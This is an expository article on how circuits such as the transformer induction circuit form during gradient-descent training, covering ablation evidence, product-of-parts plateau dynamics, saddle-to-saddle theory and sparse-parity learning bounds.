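# Gradual formation of modular circuits in trained neural networks

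## What circuits are and why some seem too intricate to form gradually

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its *weights*, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start at random, and training changes them by *gradient descent*. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the *loss*, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. For a language model, the examples are passages of text cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token.

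Researchers who analyse a trained network often find a group of components that together carry out one recognisable computation. They call this group a *circuit*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are components and the edges are flows of information between them. In some circuits, no component seems useful without the others. It is hard to see how training could build such a circuit gradually, since each step makes only a small change to the weights, chosen to reduce the loss.

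Researchers can investigate this puzzle with checkpoints and ablations. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at a given step of training, so researchers can run the same test on one network at many stages of its training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares studying a finished network to anatomy and studying its checkpoints to embryology. An *ablation* switches off a part of the network, or replaces that part's output with an average, to see what the network can no longer do.

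The related term *module* has two meanings in this literature. A structural module is a group of units connected strongly to each other and weakly to everything else. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) measures how cleanly trained networks divide into such groups. A functional module is a set of parts that serves one function, wherever they are in the network. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) argues that the functional sense is better because distinct functions often have to share information, which makes strict structural borders a poor guide.

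A network can be strongly modular in structure but only weakly modular in function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks out of two blocks of 25 neurons. Each block received the image of one digit, and they varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the blocks that existed. The usual index of structural modularity for this layout is Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the blocks are unconnected. Even at Q above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist, the blocks specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. A circuit is a module in the functional sense, so its formation does not imply that the network has split into separate clusters.

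### The induction circuit

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for every token in the text, called the *residual stream*, and each layer reads from these vectors and adds its results back into them. *Attention heads* are the components that move information from one token to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. At position *i*, a head computes a query vector qᵢ from the residual stream, and at each position *j* up to *i* it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ scores how well the two positions match, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head multiplies each value by its attention weight, sums the results, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the residual stream at position *i*.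 The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head draws on, while separate learned weights determine what information it moves from them.

The best-studied circuit made of such heads continues sequences that have already occurred in the text: after A B … A, it predicts B. Here are the first eight tokens of an example from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*:

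7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8

The last token, 8, also appeared in third position, followed by a 3. If the pattern repeats, the next token will be 3. The *induction circuit* makes this prediction in two steps.

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* directs its attention at every position to the position just before, and copies the identity of that neighbour across. The 3 in fourth place now carries the mark "came after 8". The 3 in seventh place carries the mark "came after 9".
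2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the final 8 forms a query from the token 8 and compares it with the keys of the earlier positions. These keys come from the marks and not from the tokens themselves, so the match is at the fourth position. The head attends there, reads off the token 3 and raises its probability as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the heads K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of the other. Ignoring the rest of the model, the score between positions *i* and *j* is e(tᵢ)ᵀ W e(tⱼ₋₁), where e(t) is the vector representing token *t* and tⱼ₋₁ is the token just before position *j*. The matrix W is the product of the previous-token head's output weights and the induction head's query and key weights. If either set of weights is zero, W is zero and the induction head cannot match tokens.

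The induction head can read the marks only after an earlier layer has written them to the residual stream, so the circuit needs two layers. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but never in models with one. One-layer models used cruder statistics, such as a higher probability for C when the current token is B and A appears somewhere earlier.

The basic two-head circuit also can't distinguish between multiple earlier matches. If the ninth token is indeed 3, it matches two earlier 3s, one followed by 1 and the other by 8. A circuit that matches on the last two tokens can distinguish them, because only one of those 3s came after an 8. Some of the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a first-layer head that attended slightly further back than one token, presumably to match on more than one token.

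### Three meanings of "gradual"

Such a circuit can form gradually in at least three senses. Its formation is *gradual in weights* if the circuit's weights change in small steps. It is *gradual in behaviour* if the measured ability rises smoothly rather than in a short burst. It is *staged* if the circuit passes through identifiable intermediate forms, such as a period in which the previous-token head already works but no induction head does. Gradualness in weights is the weakest claim, since gradient descent with a small step size can hardly proceed in any other way.

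The weights can grow at a steady rate while the ability grows unevenly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the score on the right position is the product of two weights, *a* in the previous-token head and *b* in the induction head, and 99 other positions each score zero. Both weights start at 0 and grow by 0.01 per step. The share of attention on the right position is then eᵃᵇ / (eᵃᵇ + 99).

| Step | a and b | Attention on the right position |
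|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 150 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 36% |
| 250 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 300 | 3.0 | 99% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 100% |

Three quarters of the total gain occurs between steps 150 and 250, although nothing special happens to either weight then. This example also has no stages, because the two heads are equally far along at every step.

A similar burst occurs in real models. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues saved dozens of snapshots of each model during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared within a short window early in training. In the same window, the model's ability to use earlier text improved abruptly and the loss curve showed a bump. This is good evidence that the behaviour did not emerge gradually, but the weights may still have changed steadily, since steady growth could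 produce a burst of the same shape, as in the table.

Researchers use *progress measures*, which are quantities computed from a model's internals, to track how far a circuit has formed even while performance is flat. Nanda and colleagues used such measures to show that, in networks trained on modular addition, a mechanism was growing well before accuracy on unseen problems jumped. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive a progress measure from an analysis of the finished mechanism, then apply it to earlier checkpoints. So it will register progress towards that mechanism but may miss other things the parts were doing along the way.

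How abrupt a change looks also depends on how behaviour is measured. Exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. According to Barez and colleagues, this explains some of the abrupt changes reported in the literature but not all of them, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures.

### The intricacy argument

The suspicion that some circuits are too intricate for small steps can be laid out as an argument with three premises.

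1. The circuit needs every one of its parts.
2. Parts without the others earn no *partial credit*: neither an incomplete circuit nor any part on its own lowers the loss.
3. Gradient descent builds only what lowers the loss now.

Therefore the circuit cannot form gradually, by small steps that each lower the loss. Each premise calls for its own kind of evidence.

Ablating parts of a circuit is the natural way to test whether it needs all of them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports such a test on two language models of about a billion parameters each. In Pythia 1B, ablating eight previous-token heads reduced the model's accuracy at continuing synthetic repeated sequences from 4.05% to zero, while ablating matched random heads raised it to 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, ablating nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 1.00% to zero, while ablating random heads raised it to 2.20%. The two-step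 account predicts that accuracy would fall when previous-token heads are removed, but the starting accuracies were very low. The experiment also removed these heads together, so it shows that the model depends on the group, not that it depends on each head.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of it could apparently do some of what the induction heads do.

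This evidence is also limited because, as Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head in the final model shows only that the behaviour depends on that head at that checkpoint. A part that the finished circuit depends on may have been dispensable when the circuit was half built, which is the stage the intricacy argument is about.

Testing whether part of a circuit lowers the loss on its own therefore requires looking at the loss earlier in training, or calculating from the statistics of the data what that part could predict alone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) took the first approach. It trained two-layer transformers to pick out the correct label from the context, then cut the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output. In the trained model, the cut only reduced accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints it did hurt performance,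 so for a time the first-layer heads had been lowering the loss without help from the second layer. An incomplete circuit therefore appears to have been useful, but the cut affects all first-layer heads at once, so it cannot show whether the heads that lowered the loss early were the ones that later provided input to the induction heads.

The premise about partial credit also depends on what counts as an incomplete circuit. The argument treats each part as either present or absent, but weights can take any value, so a network can contain weak versions of both heads at once. In the invented example, raising *a* alone has no effect while *b* is exactly zero. With both weights at 0.5, however, attention on the correct position is 1.3% instead of 1%. This gain is too small to notice in a loss curve, but the argument strictly requires no gain at all.

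Theory and controlled training runs can test the claim that gradient descent builds only what lowers the loss now. The claim is roughly true of a single step, but each step uses a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise can push weights in directions with no overall benefit. Many training set-ups also include weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights whether or not the loss falls. A part of a circuit may also grow because it lowers the loss on quite different examples, and so already be present when another part can use it. Researchers can test how much the parts depend on each other's arrival by supplying one from the start and checking whether the circuit then forms sooner.

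### Three conjectures about how the induction circuit forms

In a speculative appendix to their paper, Nanda and colleagues ask how the induction circuit can form during training. They reason that a circuit is an algorithm, and each step of an algorithm makes sense only if the other steps are present. Networks, however, train by following smooth gradients. Before either of the circuit's two heads exists, no gradient encourages either one to form, so gradient descent should never find the circuit, yet it does. They suggest three possible explanations.

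They first suggest that partial circuits are present at initialisation, an idea they take from the lottery-ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin (2018). A layer with random weights contains weak, overlapping fragments of many possible circuits. Over many batches, the gradients on a useless fragment average out to zero. The gradients on a useful fragment are also noisy, but they average to a small push in a consistent direction, which gradually strengthens the fragment.

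Alternatively, the weights may drift at random until a half-formed previous-token head and a half-formed induction head happen to work together. The combination then lowers the loss, and gradient descent can complete it.

The remaining suggestion is that one part was first useful for something else and other parts then developed around it. Nanda and colleagues call this "evolution", by analogy with the eye, whose light-sensitive membrane was somewhat useful before there was a lens. They find the explanation natural, but one of their examples shows that it cannot be a full explanation.

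The example is a task in which they trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to predict repeated subsequences. The tokens are random and independent, except that one stretch occurs twice, as 8 3 1 9 does here:

7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5

In English, the word before the current one often helps predict the next. For example, the words likely to follow "York" depend on whether "New" comes before it. In these random sequences the previous token never helps, because it is statistically independent of the next one. A previous-token head alone cannot reduce the loss, so it cannot have formed first because it was useful for something else. The model still forms an induction circuit, and the loss drops sharply when it does. This happens even when every training sequence is new, so memorised examples are not part of the explanation.

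The example is strong evidence against prior usefulness as a complete explanation, because it shows that an induction circuit can form without a previous-token head that is useful on its own. Language models may form their induction circuits differently, since such a head does help predict ordinary text on its own.

The case that a head is useless on its own is also stronger for the previous-token head than for the induction head. Nanda and colleagues argue that the induction head cannot be useful alone either, because it has to compose with a previous-token head. That is true of its matching, but its copying might help before there is anything to match on. Every token in the second copy has, by construction, already appeared in the sequence, so a head that simply raised the probability of all earlier tokens should lower the loss a little. Elhage and colleagues found this crude copying to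 be common in a one-layer model, where 10 of the 12 heads appeared to do it. The early benefit from copying is an inference from the statistics of the task and would need a measurement to confirm it.

Nanda and colleagues also doubt that a random walk would find the induction circuit, because the circuit is fairly complicated and occupies a small region of the space of possible models. They add that their progress measures for modular addition rose steadily before accuracy jumped, which is not what we would expect if training had found that circuit by chance. However, this evidence comes from a different circuit, so it bears only indirectly on induction.

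They lean towards the explanation that partial circuits already exist at initialisation. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens outputs a blend that includes the previous token. An induction head that reads this blend gets a very weak version of the signal it would get from a proper previous-token head, and that may be enough for a gradient to act on. They suspect that all three explanations contribute, and that random drift could help by tilting the even head slightly towards the previous token. If this is right, the loss should hardly move while both heads are rough, because improving one gains little when the other is poor, and then fall faster and faster as each makes the other more useful. The sharp drop in the repeated-subsequence task fits that expectation, but it would fit a chance discovery equally well, so the loss curve alone cannot distinguish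 between the two.

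## Theory: how parts that need each other can grow together

The weights start as small random numbers, so a weak version of almost every part of a circuit exists from the first step. Whether gradient descent can strengthen these parts depends on the size of the gradient on each one.

### A circuit as a product

Consider a model whose output is the product of K numbers, a₁a₂…a_K, and whose correct output is 1. Each number is the strength of one part of a circuit. If any part is zero, so is the output. With squared error, the loss is

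L = ½ (1 − a₁a₂…a_K)²

and gradient descent with very small steps changes a₁ at the rate

da₁/dt = (1 − a₁a₂…a_K) · a₂a₃…a_K.

The bracket is the remaining error, and the rest is the product of all the other parts. The gradient for a₁ is small when the other parts are small, but it is zero only if one of them is exactly zero. If a₂ is the only part at zero, its gradient is not zero, because the other parts are nonzero, so a₂ starts to grow and the rest follow. Training gets stuck only if two or more parts are exactly zero, which practically never happens with a random start.

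If all the parts start equal, they stay equal, and each grows at the rate da/dt = aᴷ⁻¹(1 − aᴷ). The table gives the time until the output reaches half its target. One unit of time is 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, so it is 100 steps when η = 0.01.

| Number of parts | Each part starts at 0.1 | Each part starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |

With two parts, each part grows at a rate proportional to its size, so growth is exponential and starting ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units of time. With three parts, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the size, and starting ten times smaller makes the plateau about ten times longer. With four parts, the same change makes it a hundred times longer. With K ≥ 3 parts and a starting size of a₀, the plateau lasts roughly 1 / ((K − 2) a₀ᴷ⁻²).

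Here is the whole course of training for three parts that start at 0.01:

| Time | Each part | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 95 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 98 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.400 |
| 99 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.171 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

By time 90 every part has grown tenfold, but the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. Almost all of the remaining fall happens in the last five time units. The circuit's weights change gradually while its behaviour changes abruptly, and it forms without stages. Each small step lowers the loss, though at the start doubling one part lowers it by only about one millionth.

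The premise about partial credit is therefore false for circuits that behave like products, although it is nearly true for most of training. About half of all random starts have a negative product, and gradient descent then shrinks every part. The squares of the parts all fall at the same rate, so the part with the smallest magnitude reaches zero first and changes sign. This makes the product positive, and all the parts then grow in magnitude. Only an exact tie for the smallest magnitude prevents this.

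Noise is a more serious complication. With three parts at 0.01, the push on each is 0.0001. If the gradient from a single batch typically differs from the average by 0.01, reducing the error to the size of the push requires averaging over about 10,000 batches. Meanwhile, the noise moves the weights, which may weaken or strengthen the parts.

Weight decay can prevent the circuit from forming. Suppose it shrinks each part at the rate λa. With two parts, growth near the start is a − λa, so the parts still grow as long as λ is below 1. With three parts, it is a² − λa, which is negative whenever a is smaller than λ. Parts that start at 0.01 with λ = 0.02 therefore shrink to zero, even though the complete circuit would lower the loss by far more than the weight penalty would add. The intricacy argument is correct in this case, because small downhill steps from this start do not reach the better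 solution.

The length of the plateau also depends on the optimiser. Most language models train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are. In an idealised version without noise, every part moves at the same fixed speed however small its gradient is. Starting from 0.01 and moving at speed 1, the output reaches half its target after 0.70 units of time with two parts, 0.78 with three and 0.83 with four. The loss is still flat at first and then drops, because the output is a product of rising numbers, but the enormous differences between two, three and four parts disappear. With real training noise, the running estimate includes the noise as well, so Adam speeds up a part less than this when its signal is much smaller than its noise. The plateau lengths in the tables are therefore a poor forecast for a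 language model, though the shape of the curve is more robust to the change of optimiser.

### When the parts are vectors or matrices

The parts of a real circuit must point in the right direction as well as be large enough. The simplest case is a target matrix with entries aᵢbⱼ, where *a* and *b* are vectors of length one. Such a matrix has *rank* one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. A model learns it as xᵢyⱼ. With squared error summed over the entries, the vectors change as follows:

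dx/dt = (b·y) a − |y|² x

dy/dt = (a·x) b − |x|² y

The term (b·y)a pulls *x* towards its target, with a strength that depends on how well *y* already matches *b*. The term −|y|²x shrinks all of *x*. In 100 dimensions, a random vector of length one typically has a component of about 0.1 along any given direction, so nearly all of *x* and *y* is irrelevant at first.

As the irrelevant components shrink, the loss falls from about 1 to about ½, which is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. It stays near ½ while the small correct components reinforce each other, then falls to zero along an S-curve. The early drop comes from removing random output, so a falling loss at the start of training does not by itself show that a circuit is forming.

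A target of higher rank is a sum of several such products, and the model learns it with several pairs of vectors. Simulations in 100 dimensions show a longer plateau for rank 10 than for rank 1, but no plateau for rank 100. At full rank there are as many vectors as dimensions, so the random initial vectors together cover every target direction, and each direction has a noticeable gradient from the start. The vectors are also learned at different times, which smooths the overall loss curve. With Adam, however, the plateau returns at full rank, so whether the curve is smooth depends on both the task and the optimiser.

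An attention head has four interdependent matrices, which produce its queries, keys, values and outputs. A toy version of the problem rewards the model for matching a known target head in all four. Training then moves the query matrix toward its target at a rate proportional to the overlap between the learned value–output product and the correct one. If this overlap is negative, the query matrix moves away from the target. Reversing the signs of two matrices together leaves the head unchanged, so many equivalent solutions exist, and training usually finds one nearby. In simulations, the loss plateaus until the signs agree and then drops suddenly.

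This toy problem omits the softmax, and its loss is the distance to a known head, whereas a language model is trained to predict text. Omitting the softmax matters for the argument about partial credit, because with a softmax, a head whose queries and keys are all zero still spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. Its values can therefore carry some information, and receive a gradient, before its queries and keys learn to match.

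### Linear networks learn one component at a time

The two-part product also appears inside whole networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with a hidden layer but no nonlinearity, so the output is the input multiplied by two weight matrices. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its training is not linear, because the gradient on each matrix contains the other matrix.

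They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent components, using the singular value decomposition. Each component links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, with a strength *s*. Suppose the network has weight *a* from the input pattern to the hidden layer and weight *b* from there to the output pattern. Then

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

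where τ is the reciprocal of the learning rate. For s = 1 this is exactly the product example with two parts. If *a* and *b* start equal, their product u = ab follows an S-curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The time a component takes to learn is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. If two components with strengths 4 and 1 both start from u₀ = 0.000001, the stronger one is half learned after 1.9τ and the weaker one after 6.9τ. In between, the network has one finished component and almost nothing of the other. The network therefore learns in stages, but the two halves of each component's circuit grow together.

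The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the components do not interfere with each other at the start of training. Saxe and colleagues found that it was a good approximation for a linear network with small random initial weights, trained on 32 input patterns that each had 1,000 output features. A network with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly on the same task, although they expected this agreement to depend on the problem.

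*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) had already shown that these networks have no bad local minima. Every point where the gradient is zero is either a best possible solution or a *saddle*, a point from which the loss falls in some directions. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle. Training that starts near it moves slowly at first, because the gradient there is small, and then moves away.

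### From one saddle to the next

More recent theory extends this picture to networks that visit several saddles in turn. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe two-layer networks that start with very small weights. They divide the neurons, the individual units of the hidden layer, into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. Training alternates between two phases:

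1. On a plateau, the active neurons have settled. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction in which its output would correlate with the remaining error. Its direction changes much faster than its size, so it can become well aligned while it still contributes almost nothing.
2. Eventually one dormant neuron becomes large enough to affect the output. It turns active, and the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new remaining error for the dormant neurons to align with.

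The time a neuron needs to become active depends on an exponent κ, which in simple cases counts how many of its weights multiply together. This time grows with the logarithm of 1/(starting size) when κ = 2 and as a power of 1/(starting size) when κ is larger, as in the product example.

One of their cases, a transformer with attention but no softmax, is close to a circuit of interdependent parts. It is trained to fit a linear relationship from examples in its input. In the simplest version, each head has a query vector, a key vector and a value weight, and its usefulness is proportional to the product of the three, so a head does nothing if any of them is zero. All three still grow from small random values. Heads become active one by one, and each head's query and key align with the strongest pattern in the inputs that no active head has yet captured.

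Kunin and colleagues also studied modular addition, using a two-layer network that squares its hidden values. The network added numbers modulo 20, each encoded as a shifted copy of a signal made of three waves, of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last. In the ordinary encoding, which marks each number with a single 1 among zeros, all the waves have equal strength, so this result would not predict which one the network learns first. The network also trained on every possible pair of numbers, so the result does not address the delay before a network generalises to unseen pairs.

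Their proof that the account matches gradient descent covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, and only in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. For other cases, they rely on partial derivations and close agreement with simulations. They also acknowledge that loss curves in practice do not always show visible steps.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, ask why the stages run from simple to complex. They count the effective units in a layer, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied across an image) or an attention head. A wide layer can behave exactly like a narrower one, for example when some of its units are zero. If the narrow network has reached its best solution, the gradient in the matching wide network is also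 zero, and that point is usually a saddle. Training can leave the saddle by adding one effective unit, improve the network as far as that unit allows, and arrive at the next saddle.

These results about saddles hold for fully connected, convolutional and self-attention layers, including attention with a softmax and layers in deep networks. The analysis of how training moves between the saddles covers only two-layer networks in which each unit's response is linear or quadratic in its incoming weights. This class includes attention without a softmax.

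Zhang and colleagues found that the stages have different causes in these two cases. In linear networks, they come from the data, since stronger components grow faster across all units. In the quadratic case, they come from the random initialization, because a unit that starts slightly larger than the others gets further and further ahead. In a simplified version, each unit grows at a rate equal to the square of its size. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has only reached 0.08. Under exponential growth, the second would still be 90% as large as the first.

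The difference leads to predictions that they confirmed in simulations. Adding heads to the attention model shortens its plateaus, because when more heads start at random values, the gaps between neighbouring ones are smaller. Adding neurons to a linear network has little effect. Making all components of the data equally strong removes the later plateaus in the linear network but only shortens them in the attention model. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus in both.

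Training does not always go through these stages. When the starting weights are random and large, training generally stays far from the saddles. Two-layer tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle either, because they do not become equivalent to a narrower network when their neurons align.

The theory supports staged learning in which each stage adds a whole working unit, such as a complete attention head, rather than half of a mechanism that is completed later. The induction circuit, however, needs heads in two different layers. Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers of a deep network gain units at each increase in complexity, so their theory does not predict whether the previous-token head should form before the induction head.

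### The first escape in deeper networks

Results are firmer on how long a deep network takes to leave its first plateau. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) consider a network whose first *r* layers start with weights of small size ε, while the remaining layers start at ordinary size. As ε shrinks, the time to leave the plateau does not grow if *r* = 1, grows like log(1/ε) if *r* = 2, and grows like 1/εʳ⁻² if *r* is 3 or more. They derive this scaling, which matches the product example, for networks with smooth nonlinearities.

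The scaling therefore depends on the number of weak layers, not the total depth. A ten-layer network with two weak layers has only a logarithmic delay. Similarly, in the product example, if one of three parts starts at full strength, the other two grow exponentially, as in a two-part circuit. Supplying one part of a circuit in advance should therefore shorten the plateau, a prediction that experiments on induction circuits can test.

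The escape time is also inversely proportional to Γ, the strength of the average correlation between the inputs and the target. The derivation requires Γ to be above zero. If no simple correlation exists, as in parity problems, this mechanism cannot start the small parts growing. The results also assume squared error and cover only the first escape. When the network outputs a single number, it starts learning several features of the target together as it leaves the plateau, in proportions fixed in advance, so a drop in the loss need not correspond to exactly one new component.

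*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies deep networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. It proves that along the best escape route, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. This fits the idea of a simple first stage, but doesn't show that a sequence of later stages follows.

### Parts that do not have to wait

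None of the parts in the product example can do anything alone, but some parts of a transformer can. The residual stream carries each token straight to the output, so the output weights can learn which tokens tend to follow it even without attention.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what this implies for the first steps of training. They analysed transformers that have attention layers but no other hidden layers, trained to predict the next token in natural text. They expanded the gradient on each weight matrix and kept only its *leading term*, the part that dominates while the weights are still close to zero. After *s* steps with learning rate η, the matrices are approximately as follows, when *s* is large enough for the counting terms to simplify:

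| Weights | Size after s steps | What the leading term contains |
|---|---|---|
| Output | sη | How often one token directly follows another |
| Value | (sη)²/2 | Which tokens occur earlier in the context, combined with the statistics of adjacent tokens |
| Query–key | (sη)⁴/8 | How well one token predicts what follows another |

The powers of *t* come from the way the matrices multiply each other. The output weights have a gradient from the start, so they grow in proportion to time *t*. The gradient on the value weights contains the output weights, so it also grows like *t*, and the value weights grow like t²/2. The gradient on the query–key weights contains the product of the two, which grows like t³/2, so the query–key weights grow like t⁴/8.

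The derivation also works if every weight starts at exactly zero, a point the product example would never leave. The output weights lower the loss on their own, their growth gives the value weights a gradient, and growth in both gives the query–key weights a gradient. Partial credit is therefore a consequence of the transformer's layout, at least for these parts. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds a compatible order in a simplified attention model. The query and key weights remain close to their small starting size, because their gradient vanishes to first order near zero, while the other weights grow and settle into a simple pattern.

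The mathematical guarantee covers only the first five training steps for a model with three layers, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the settings Im and colleagues used in one experiment. The measured agreement lasted much longer. They trained this model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared its weights with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. A low learning rate also keeps the model near its starting point for longer, so a run at ten times the rate was a harder test. In that run, the similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

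They then tested the predictions on Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and public checkpoints. It has additional hidden layers and several heads per layer, so its weights cannot match the formulas directly. They therefore fed the model one token at a time, computed which tokens it treated as related in each layer, and compared the results with the predicted relationships. Early in training, the match was very strong in every layer for the token representations, and in every layer but the first for attention. As training continued, the model matched the predictions less closely, beginning with the earlier layers.

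This is good evidence that a real language model starts from simple word associations. But the test used single tokens, so it provides little evidence about circuits that compare positions in a text. The leading terms are also the same for every layer, so they cannot explain why one layer develops a previous-token head and a later one an induction head. This difference has to come from later changes. Im and colleagues examined individual heads in three layers of Pythia-1.4B, and the heads in layer 13 became different from one another sooner than those in layers 2 and 24.

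## Theory: tasks that give no reward for a partial solution

In the product example, weak versions of all the parts together reduce the loss slightly, and gradient descent can build on that improvement. The intricacy argument is stronger for tasks where no simple pattern in the input predicts the answer. The standard example is *sparse parity*.

The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the others. The label is the product of k of these bits, so it is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner sees inputs and labels but does not know which k bits matter. Here is the label for k = 3, when the relevant bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃:

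| x₁ | x₂ | Label if x₃ = +1 | Label if x₃ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Every row contains one +1 and one −1, so a learner that knows x₁ and x₂ but not x₃ is right half the time. The same is true of any rule that ignores a relevant bit, because flipping that bit changes the label but not the rule's output. A circuit that reads only two of the three bits is therefore no more accurate than random guessing.

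Every wrong guess agrees with the label exactly half the time, however many of the right bits it contains. With n = 50 there are 19,600 possible triples, and the guess x₁x₂x₁₇, which contains two of the right bits, scores no better than x₄x₉x₁₇, which contains none. The difficulty is in the search, because a few examples are enough to identify the right triple. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so 25 examples almost always leave only the right one.

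### The cost of learning from averages

A *statistical-query* learner learns from averages over the data instead of individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent with large batches learns in roughly this way, since each gradient is an average over many examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the known lower bound for statistical-query learners that make T queries: T/τ² must be at least of order nᵏ.

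The bound holds because different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of a query's correlations with all the candidates add up to at most 1. If τ = 0.1, at most 100 candidates can have a correlation of 0.1 or more, and the same answer is acceptable for all the others. A query therefore eliminates about 100 candidates at best. With three relevant bits among 50, the learner needs roughly 200 queries. With 20 relevant bits, there are 47 trillion candidates, and the learner needs roughly 470 billion queries. Asking for more precise answers reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples.

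A learner that uses individual examples can avoid this limit. If all the labels are correct, each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits are relevant, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in polynomial time. Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, and researchers believe that noisy sparse parity takes about nᵏ computational steps.

Gradient descent can also avoid the bound if the batches are small. *On the universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) describes a network whose structure and starting weights make gradient descent imitate another learning algorithm. Trained on one example at a time, this network can learn parities in polynomial time, even with a little noise in the gradients. This is no longer possible with large enough batches. The bound therefore applies to learning from noisy averages rather than to every form of gradient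 descent. However, the network is a theoretical construction and does not show how ordinary networks behave.

### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak and colleagues trained ordinary networks to compute the parity of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They used 15 main configurations, from a single neuron with an unusual activation function to two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, with at least one learning rate, the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 random starts. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

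The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, so the networks came near the statistical-query bound on these small problems. The exponent was higher for larger inputs.

In most configurations, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. A random search that eventually hits on the right bits would produce the same curve, but three other results count against that explanation:

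- A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try. In a million training runs, none succeeded near the start.
- Runs with the same starting weights took similar times, even when they saw different examples.
- A random search should speed up in proportion to the number of neurons searching. Very wide networks, with up to three million neurons, showed no such speed-up.

Barak and colleagues also found that the weights on the relevant bits were already growing during the plateau, and that the loss began to fall only once these weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones. Their progress measure was the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose visibly while the loss was flat, and it followed a clearly different path when the network was trained on random labels.

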